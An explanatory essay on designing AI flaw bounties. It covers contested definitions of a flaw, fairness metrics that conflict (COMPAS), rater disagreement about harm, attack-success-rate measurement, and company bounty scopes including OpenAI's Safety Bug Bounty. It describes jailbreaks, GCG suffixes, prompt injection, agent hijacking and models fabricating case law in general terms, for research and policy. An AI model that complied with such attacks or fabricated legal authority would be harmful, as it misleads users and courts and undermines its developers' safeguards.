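# Designing AI flaw bounties when the definition of a flaw is contested

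## What is an AI flaw bounty, and how does a flaw differ from a security bug?

An AI flaw bounty is a program that pays outsiders for showing unwanted behaviour in an AI system. It is modelled on the bug bounty, a company's standing offer to pay people who report security weaknesses in its products. The behaviour may be a security weakness, but it may also be an unfair ranking, a set of dangerous instructions or a false claim stated confidently. A program that targets unfair or discriminatory behaviour is usually called a bias bounty. The organisation that runs and pays for a program is its sponsor, often the system's developer, and the people who send in reports are submitters.

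Deciding which reports deserve payment can be difficult. In a 2024 contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, for example, a submitter with a background in policy research asked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, for legal advice. OLMo readily gave it, and some of it was wrong or made up. The model card, the developer's public document on what a model is for and how well it performs, described OLMo as supporting all common uses of a language model. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) concede in *To Err is AI* that a reader could take this to include legal advice. Another of the developer's documents ruled out that use, but the contestants had not seen it.

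The report describes a flaw if the model lacked a competence claimed in the card. It describes an expected error if the model gave wrong answers no more often than users of language models should expect. If legal advice is a permitted use, giving it is not a fault, and only the quality of the advice can be criticized. The judges, who came from the Allen Institute and from the UL Research Institutes, a safety research body, responded by explicitly excluding legal advice in the card, but whether that fixes anything depends on the definition of a flaw.

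The idea of paying for such reports dates from 2018. In May, *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms* (Elazari Bar On, 2018) proposed a market in which outside auditors would earn money and reputation for finding "bias bugs" and deceptive behaviour. This work then carried legal risk under US anti-hacking law. In August, *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI* (Rubinovitz, 2018) suggested that large companies extend their existing bug bounties to bias. Twitter ran the first public program in July 2021, a challenge on its image-cropping algorithm, according to *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* (Halladay, 2022).

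### The life of a report

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) adapt a reporting process from security practice. The submitter sends a set of inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that these contradict the model card. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask for more: the system concerned, timestamps, steps for reproducing the behaviour and the policies it violates. If the complaint concerns outputs, they also want a measure of how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

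Next, the sponsor's staff, often working through a bounty platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, triage the reports. They set aside any that are invalid, duplicate or outside the scope, which is the written list of systems and behaviours that the program will consider. Triage takes a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of their 200 reports to a small peer review. They ran quick checks first, returned most reports to their submitters at the first check, and kept the full review for reports that passed.

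The sponsor's specialists then validate the remaining reports. They check whether the behaviour is real, within scope and contrary to what the developer intended. They may ask for more data, or reject a report if they think its samples are unrepresentative. The same people may also rate severity, as OpenAI's security team does for conventional vulnerabilities under the company's *CVE assignment policy*. Security teams can use a common numerical scale for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but no scale for AI harms is as widely accepted. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that their categories of flaw and harm did not translate easily from one system to another.

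The sponsor pays for the reports it accepts, usually by severity. A submitter whose report is rejected may be able to appeal, and both Bugcrowd and HackerOne have procedures for this.

Disclosure, the last step, involves both sides. In security, the reporter usually keeps the finding private for an embargo period while the supplier prepares a fix, and the two agree on a publication date. Cattell and colleagues give the example of researchers who waited 90 days to publish after telling OpenAI about an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT. With an AI flaw, the only public result may be a revised model card, and others who need to know about the flaw may not hear of it. Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

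### What security means by a vulnerability

The reference point for a security bug is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international catalogue that gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability in two clauses. The first clause describes a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity that nobody can alter data or systems without permission, and availability that the system works when its users need it. The second clause describes a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". This clause is older than the rules, since *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*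 (2021) quotes it as the definition of the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports.

Security still involves judgement. The CVE Program expects disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability and has a procedure for disputes. It also allows for changes in attitude. Sending data over a network as plain text was once ordinary and can now count as a vulnerability. But the disputes are limited, because an issue with no security impact should not count. Two engineers who disagree about how serious a leaked password is will still agree that it was supposed to be secret.

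AI systems don't fit this definition neatly, for several reasons. The first is that their developers and users expect some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and a report of thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data. But a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. The CVE Program similarly says that a way around a security tool's inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless, for instance, the technique is fundamentally ineffective.

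A model may also refuse a request on one run and comply on the next, so systems can't be cleanly divided into vulnerable and not vulnerable. The developer of a hosted model can change it without telling users, after which nobody can reproduce the behaviour. Sponsors can deal with varying outputs by setting a minimum success rate. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* describes a bounty that requires attacks that hijack an AI agent to work at least half of the time. This threshold is a convention, since a hijack that works one time in ten could still do great damage if the agent handles thousands of tasks.

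Some harms involve no attacker. McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that language models had invented. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, though nobody had broken into anything or tried to make the models fail.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes these differences as a reason to keep models out of the CVE catalogue. It argues that bias, memorisation of training data and susceptibility to adversarial inputs are statistical behaviours of models in general. An identifier for one model would only restate that models behave this way, and would give users nothing to patch. The paper compares this to a database that runs a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies in the application that let the query through. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that an attacker has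 corrupted through its training data, because people can track the corrupted file as a distinct object.

This argument is persuasive about what belongs in a catalogue of discrete, fixable weaknesses, but it leaves open where someone who has found a biased model should report it. OpenAI also keeps jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse) and hallucinations out of its CVE policy, but it directs such reports to other channels. One of them, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, opened in March 2026 and takes reports that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. For flaws outside its listed categories, the company considers payment case by case where there is a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy. The requirement for a discrete remedy comes from security, and a statistical bias may not have one, since removing it can mean retraining the model or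 changing what it is for.

### Two working definitions of a flaw

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the developer's stated intent and scope for the model. Intent covers the model's purpose, intended uses and expected performance, while scope covers the boundaries of its operation, including known limitations. A report succeeds by showing that the model departs from what the developer has published about its intent and scope.

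Longpre and colleagues start from the security definition and widen it. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy, and the policy may concern safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. No attacker is necessary, and no harm need have occurred yet. (When harm has occurred, the event is an incident, and the flaw is what made it possible.)

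The table applies both definitions to some cases. The verdicts are readings of the definitions, and a judge could contest several of them.

| Case | Behaviour outside stated intent and scope | Conditions that allow a policy violation |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant invents case law; its card covers all common uses | Flaw, if it errs more than the card leads users to expect | Flaw, if there is an implicit policy against misleading users |
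| The same assistant, after the card excludes legal advice | Rejected as out of scope, unless legal advice is a common use | Flaw: the policy is now explicit and the assistant still breaks it |
| A base model with no safeguards writes hate speech, as its card warns | No flaw | Depends on whose policy applies |
| An image generator departs from demographic rates that its card promises | Flaw, perhaps with some tolerance for error | Flaw |
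| An image generator favours one group; its card is silent on the matter | Doubtful, since there is no stated intent to contradict | Flaw, if the judges accept an implicit policy of fairness |

The second row shows that the word "scope" is used in two ways that can conflict. Read literally, the definition from Cattell and colleagues means that an assistant that gives legal advice contrary to its own card is acting outside its scope and so has a flaw. But in their review procedure they also use scope to exclude known problems that the developer does not plan to fix, and a report about an excluded problem fails. They soften this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for some purpose, that purpose is added to the card and becomes reportable, whatever the developer first wrote.

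When flaws are defined against a published text, such as a model card, both sides can check a report against it, and the same behavior can be a flaw in one model and an accepted limitation in another. The drawback is that the sponsor writes the text, and a sparse card leaves a submitter little to contradict. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for Mistral, a base model meant for building into other systems, is too incomplete for their process.

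Under the wider definition, a sponsor cannot exclude a flaw through the wording of its policy, but someone still has to state the implicit policy. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this "involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior". Their definition is meant for a reporting form, which uses a few yes-or-no questions to sort each report and can send it to developers, security agencies and databases. Accepting a doubtful report through such a form does little harm. A bounty sponsor has to decide whether to pay, so it needs a further rule for which implicit policies a paid report can rely on.

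### Single instances and systematic flaws

Neither definition specifies how often the behaviour must occur. A single bad output may be within the system's expected error rate, while a systematic flaw recurs across a defined class of inputs, such as questions about case law or photographs of people with darker skin.

Cattell and colleagues give a sample card for a malware detector, which states that the detector will flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand. If a customer's computers hold 100,000 harmless files, the detector can wrongly flag 100 of them and stay within that limit. A report containing only those 100 files therefore doesn't show a flaw, but a report showing that the detector flagged 500 of the 100,000 does, because that error rate is five times the limit. Judging the error rate requires knowing how many harmless files the detector got right, which a report listing only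 errors leaves out. This is why Longpre and Appel want reports about outputs to include frequencies. It also explains McGregor and colleagues' most common reason for rejecting a report, which was that it demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that the failure was systematic.

Cattell and colleagues describe failures ranging from those a developer cannot accept even once to those that matter only in the aggregate, over as many as billions of data points. They think that placing a failure on that range takes case-by-case judgement.

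### Three disagreements

People who dispute a report may disagree about which property matters, how much of a violation counts as a flaw, or who should judge. They can agree on one of these and still disagree on the others.

The target property is the property whose violation a program pays for. In the OLMo case, it could have been accuracy in answering legal questions or refusal to answer them, and a model that became more accurate might do worse at refusing. Cattell and colleagues raise a similar conflict in political neutrality, where a content moderation model could be tested for applying the rules evenly or for removing each group's posts at equal rates. If one political group breaks a platform's rules far more often than another, a model that passes the first test will remove more of that group's posts and fail the second.

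People who agree on which property a model should have can still disagree about how large a departure from it counts as a flaw. Suppose a developer promises in an image generator's card that it will show professions at the demographic rates of the United States, with no allowance for error. Any departure is then strictly a violation, but Cattell and colleagues expect that a departure within industry standards might not be recognized as one.

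It matters who decides whether something is a flaw, because the decision often requires judgement. McGregor and colleagues found that whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on what the user wanted it for, and that some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Rubinovitz assumed that the company would define bias according to its own values. The CVE Program gives suppliers less authority. Others should accept a supplier's finding that its product has a vulnerability, but if the supplier declines to list a publicly known problem, a higher body in the program makes its own decision. Cattell and colleagues want a similar check for AI flaws, especially when only the developer can verify that the problem exists.

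## Why can two sound metrics disagree about the same report?

Many fairness measures conflict mathematically, as the two tests of a moderation model's political neutrality do, so a dispute can arise even when nobody has made a mistake. Verdicts on harm also conflict, because people differ about what is harmful and researchers count harmful outputs in different ways.

### Error rates and predictive value

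Take a tool that flags the people it expects to do something, such as commit another crime or default on a loan. Four quantities describe its performance within a group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who actually do it.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of those who don't do it whom the tool flags anyway.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those who do it whom the tool misses.
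- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do it.

Someone who has no intention of committing a crime will care about the false positive rate, the chance of being flagged anyway. An official with a flagged person's file will care about PPV, the chance that the flag is right. It seems reasonable to expect a fair tool to have the same false positive rate and the same PPV for each group.

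Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities are linked. In a group of N people, pN do the thing in question, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't do it gives the false positive rate:

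FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates. Then only the first factor differs between the groups, so their false positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a PPV of 100%, where the tool never flags anyone wrongly, so the middle factor and both false positive rates are zero.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions. Calibration within groups means that in each group, about 30% of the people who score 30% do what the tool predicts, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that the people who do it have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class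 means the same for the people who don't.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. This holds for any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because a tool can nearly meet all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

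### A report that is right and a reply that is right

For example, a tool could have a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in two groups of 1,000 people, where the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In group A, it would correctly flag 400 of the 500 people who do the thing it predicts and wrongly flag 100 of the 500 who don't, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, it would correctly flag 160 of 200 and wrongly flag 40 of 800, a false positive rate of 5%.

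A submitter correctly reports that the system flags blameless members of group A at four times the rate of blameless members of group B. The sponsor replies, also correctly, that a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

Now suppose the sponsor accepts the report and improves the tool for group A, so that it wrongly flags only 25 people and still correctly flags the same 400. The false positive rates are now equal at 5%. But 400 of the 425 flags in group A are correct, so the PPV there is about 94%, compared with 80% in group B. A second submitter can report that one flag in five is wrong in group B, but only about one in seventeen in group A. The table shows this repair and two others the sponsor might have tried.

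| Setting | FPR, A and B | PPV, A and B | FNR, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 20% and 5% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
| Fewer wrong flags in A | 5% and 5% | 94% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
| Fewer flags of both kinds in A | 5% and 5% | 80% and 80% | 80% and 20% |
| More wrong flags in B | 20% and 20% | 80% and 50% | 20% and 20% |

Each repair creates a new gap for someone to report. The last repair also helps nobody, since it makes the groups equal by treating group B worse. A program that paid for any gap in any of these metrics could keep paying for as long as the base rates differed and the tool made mistakes.

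Tolerating small gaps reduces this problem. If the sponsor brought group A's false positive rate down to 12%, its PPV would be 87%, and the gap between the groups would be seven percentage points on each metric. A program that ignored gaps below ten points would pay neither submitter, and one that ignored only gaps below five would pay both. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites an empirical study which found that allowing small violations can make several criteria roughly achievable together, more so as models improve.

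### The COMPAS dispute

This dispute has already arisen over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the statistics ignored the groups' different base rates and that the tool has equal predictive value for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also disputed ProPublica's conclusion and found the scores well calibrated.

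Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' numbers were correct. Among defendants rated high risk, about the same share of each group reoffended, yet the error rates differed widely. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the identity, if PPV and the false negative rate had both been equal across groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for them, which widened the gap.

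Some of the dispute was about method. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as high risk. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the gap grows to threefold when only "High" scores count as high risk. Chouldechova also found large gaps at the stricter cutoff that critics preferred. Defendants' records did not explain the whole difference. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

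That still leaves open which metric a court should care about. Equalizing the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that letting PPV differ may be better, at least in some cases, because of how courts use the score. If a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence, a gap in false positive rates leads directly to extra punishment for people who would not have reoffended. Some risk tools instead direct people to help, and a false positive then benefits the person. The same gap could therefore be a serious flaw in one use of a tool and a minor one in another. This is awkward for a bounty on a general-purpose model, because the sponsor doesn't control how the model is used.

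The data had a weakness that affects both sides, because researchers observe only arrests and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, the recorded base rates are wrong, and every metric that relies on them may be wrong too.

### Adding criteria or changing the setting

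A sponsor cannot avoid the choice by testing for everything. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair when the groups' data differ, because some criterion outside the list will show a difference. They treat each criterion as a comparison of averages between two groups. Two groups could have the same average income but different spreads, which a comparison of average incomes would miss and a comparison of average squared incomes would catch.

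A determined bounty submitter can therefore always find another statistical difference to report. That difference may not be unfair, since few people would object to a model merely because incomes were more spread out in one group. The theorem also allows approximate fairness, because a well-chosen list shrinks the largest difference that can go undetected.

The proofs rest on assumptions that other researchers have relaxed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work that keeps the scores calibrated and separately equalizes error rates in the decisions based on them. It also reports that equal error rates and equal PPV can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the tool. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example of an imperfect model that satisfies both calibration and balance even though the groups' averages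 differ, but the model predicts a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome. These results may help someone designing a new system, but they are less useful to a judge with a report about yes-or-no flags from an existing tool whose users already differ in their base rates.

### When people disagree about harm

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could at least look up who had been arrested again. There is usually no such record of whether an AI output is harmful, so people have to judge.

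In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much those judgements vary. They asked 123 raters in the United States to each assess the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After they removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Safety experts had also labelled each conversation, and the majority of raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the majority had not. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating and poor task design.

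*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used material much closer to bounty reports. It came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest in which people submitted prompts that had led image generators to produce pictures the submitters considered unsafe. The researchers selected 1,000 entries, favouring those that had divided earlier raters. By majority vote, raters trained in safety policy had judged only 24% of these unsafe, a figure that partly reflects the selection.

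They then recruited 637 raters from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and collected at least 20 to 30 ratings of each entry. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Women tended to give higher harm scores than men, and Black raters higher scores than White raters, but the differences were modest. The probability that a woman's score exceeded a man's was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater's score exceeded a White rater's was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The gaps were smaller when raters judged how harmful other people would find an image. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of image ratings, found that women's higher scores did not depend on whether the images showed women.

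Modest average differences between groups of raters can still change the verdict on particular reports. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels by drawing five ratings for each. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged between 24 and 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. If these had been bounty reports, payment would have depended on who judged them.

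A rater's background nevertheless predicts their verdict poorly. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests accounted for 27%. The researchers chose requests ranging from harmless to extreme, which raises the requests' share, but the result suggests that balancing a panel by demographic group would leave much of the disagreement. Raters disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harm. One request that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Disputed bounty reports are likely to fall in this range too, since people seldom argue about the extremes.

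Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists used the same detailed rubric of eight five-point scales and practised together for 90 minutes beforehand. Their reliability, measured by a statistic that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. Researchers commonly regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where a wrong verdict could do the most harm.

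Reliability was lowest on the scale for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Three people are too few to show how common such splits are among psychiatrists, but the scores were so consistent that carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

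### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red-teaming studies often summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to comply with. A submitter might use a high rate as evidence of a flaw, and a sponsor might answer with a lower rate from another exercise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often mean little. Two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

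The number of attempts can greatly change the measured success rate. In one published comparison, a method that varied the model's settings succeeded on 89% of requests, while GCG, which adds a specially constructed string of text to the request, succeeded on 31%. But the first method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while GCG generated only one. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

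Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repeating harmful requests without a jailbreak. They sent each request to a Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model reached 88%, but the two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

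The choice of requests also matters. That earlier study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests may show only that the model answers acceptable questions.

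Errors by the judge, which is often another AI model, can also make equally safe systems look different. If a is the true success rate, the judge will on average report:

(share of real successes it recognizes) × a + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − a)

Suppose that attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and that the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, it recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On the second, it recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so it reports 60%. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it is the same on both systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares automated judges with 6,442 human labels, finds that the judges' errors inflate reported success rates.

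Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, isolated the effect of the judge by keeping the answers fixed. They ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, all produced under the GCG attack. The reported success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers also labelled the answers by hand and found little difference between the models, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. An evaluator called the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which made it look less safe. (The HarmBench gap could be due to chance once the number of comparisons is taken into account.)

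When harmful answers are rare, evaluators can agree on nearly all answers and still disagree about most of the harmful ones. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but most of those were plain failures. The 112 answers on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the human labeller counted as successes.

### Errors, unclear rules and values

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its source, and Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. Raters may misunderstand or mishandle the task, which calls for better instructions and quality control. The policy they are applying may be ambiguous and need clarifying. Or they may hold different values, and the organisation has to decide how to take account of them. A majority vote gives a verdict in all three cases but doesn't show which source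 caused the disagreement.

To tell them apart, Oesterling and colleagues went back to the DICES ratings and compared a simple model of each rater's apparent rules with a model of the expert labels. Some raters had mistakenly marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot had replied safely and the task was to judge the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and it was unclear from the policy whether changing the subject was enough.

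Groups of raters also differed in ways that might reflect their values. When a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and moved on to Mount Everest, Millennial raters tended to find the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age caused the difference.

The evaluators in Wan and colleagues' comparison disagreed for a similar mixture of reasons. OpenAI's tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, which is a plain error that a better tool would avoid. Some differences came from the cutoff. One evaluator scored answers from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 did. Researchers can remove that discrepancy by reporting the cutoff and using the same one throughout, though someone must still choose it. Other differences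 were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

Better measurement can therefore correct faulty judges, match the number of attempts and replace unsuitable test requests. In the COMPAS case, it could in principle show more accurately who reoffends. But it cannot settle the dispute in the two-group example, where every figure is already exact and the parties want different things from the tool.

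Unclear rules and differing values are hard to separate in practice, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. For example, to reduce the psychiatrists' disagreement about chatbots stating their limits, a sponsor could change the rubric so that a high score requires an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI. The psychiatrists would probably then agree much more often, but only because the sponsor had adopted the stricter psychiatrist's view of what a chatbot should tell its users.

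## Which flaws do AI companies' programs pay for now?

AI companies' current programs mostly avoid disputes about values. They pay for reports of damage an attacker can do, such as reading another user's files, and seldom for reports of output that is unfair, false or offensive. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for reporting policies. They also tracked policy changes up to August 2025.

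The study found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bounty program, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. The rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks, but a company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no mention of AI flaws in its policy but had fixed one that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an AI system then treats as instructions.

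The table shows how often the policies placed some common issues in or out of scope.

| Issue | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

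The numbers are small, but there is a pattern. The first three rows describe a result, such as someone seeing data they had no right to see, which judges can check without deciding how a chatbot should behave. The last three mostly concern what the model produces, and companies are divided or opposed on those. The ten acceptances of harmful output probably overstate support for paying for reports of harmful content, because the same row covers insecure output. That can include output that another program runs without checking, which is an ordinary security problem.

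Companies that accept reports of AI issues generally pay at least as much for them as for other vulnerabilities. Of the 33 programs Piao and colleagues found with public reward information for AI issues, 20 used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, 9 paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and 4 paid less.

### The reasons for exclusion

Eight companies excluded AI issues for lack of demonstrable impact. Amazon, for instance, sees "no clear application security impact" in hallucinations, and Google says a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Seven companies excluded behaviour they regarded as expected, and five excluded behaviour that nobody can reproduce consistently. Four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, considered the problem impossible to patch.

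Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Poor reproducibility weakens the evidence, but a submitter can often fix this by reporting how often the behaviour occurs. A report is less likely to lead to a repair when no patch exists, but the flaw may still have hurt someone. Whether behaviour is expected depends on the person. Engineers know that chatbots invent facts, but a patient who asks one about a dose may not.

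Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that favours the companies. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter, so perhaps the only new thing about AI is that people expect the product to prevent more harm. The comparison works well when a user asks a chatbot for abuse and gets it, but less well when a user asks an honest question and gets a false answer, because the product has then failed to do what it was made for.

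However, Piao and colleagues found that some companies had set prices for reports of bias or misuse of generated content. Skyscanner, a travel search company, gives submitters a sample query for testing bias.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, clause by clause

When Piao and colleagues surveyed the policies, OpenAI was one of eight companies that sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. It said that problems with a model are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. In March, OpenAI (2026) began paying for some of these issues through its Safety Bug Bounty. Much of the program concerns agents, AI systems that act for a user, for instance by browsing the web or running code. It also covers reports of leaked proprietary information and of ways around account controls, such as bans and checks against automation, though these reports mainly protect the company.

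Attacks that hijack agents must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold replaces an argument about unreliable behaviour with a count, but the result depends on the number of trials. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, and about a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100. For the threshold to mean much, the sponsor therefore has to specify the number of trials or rerun the attack.

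The program applies a test of **plausible and material harm** to potentially harmful agent actions that it does not list elsewhere. Because the harm need only be plausible, submitters don't have to hurt anyone. The detailed rules require them to use their own test accounts as victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. "Material" sets a minimum severity without giving a figure. Two judges could agree that an agent harmed a user by deleting their holiday photographs and still disagree about whether the loss was material.

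OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case, and one condition is that they have a discrete remediation. ITPro quotes more detailed rules, under which the company "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

This clause can make payment depend on the cause of a harm. Suppose an assistant ranks job applications from one ethnic group too low. If a badly worded line in the assistant's hidden instructions is the cause, the company can delete it, and the report might qualify. If the training data is the cause, the applicants suffer the same harm, but the report looks like a request for a better product. The submitter usually can't tell which cause is responsible.

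The detailed rules also require an issue that an attacker can abuse. The invented case law that lawyers have filed in court would not qualify, because nobody attacked anything. The case-by-case clause mentions only harm to users, so a sympathetic reviewer might accept such a report under it, but hallucination still has no discrete fix.

OpenAI's public program excludes general jailbreaks, and its examples are getting a model to use rude language or to return information that anyone can easily find with a search engine. Few people would want to pay for those. The exclusion is harder to justify when a jailbreak produces dangerous information that is difficult to find, and OpenAI handles some of these jailbreaks in private campaigns on particular harms.

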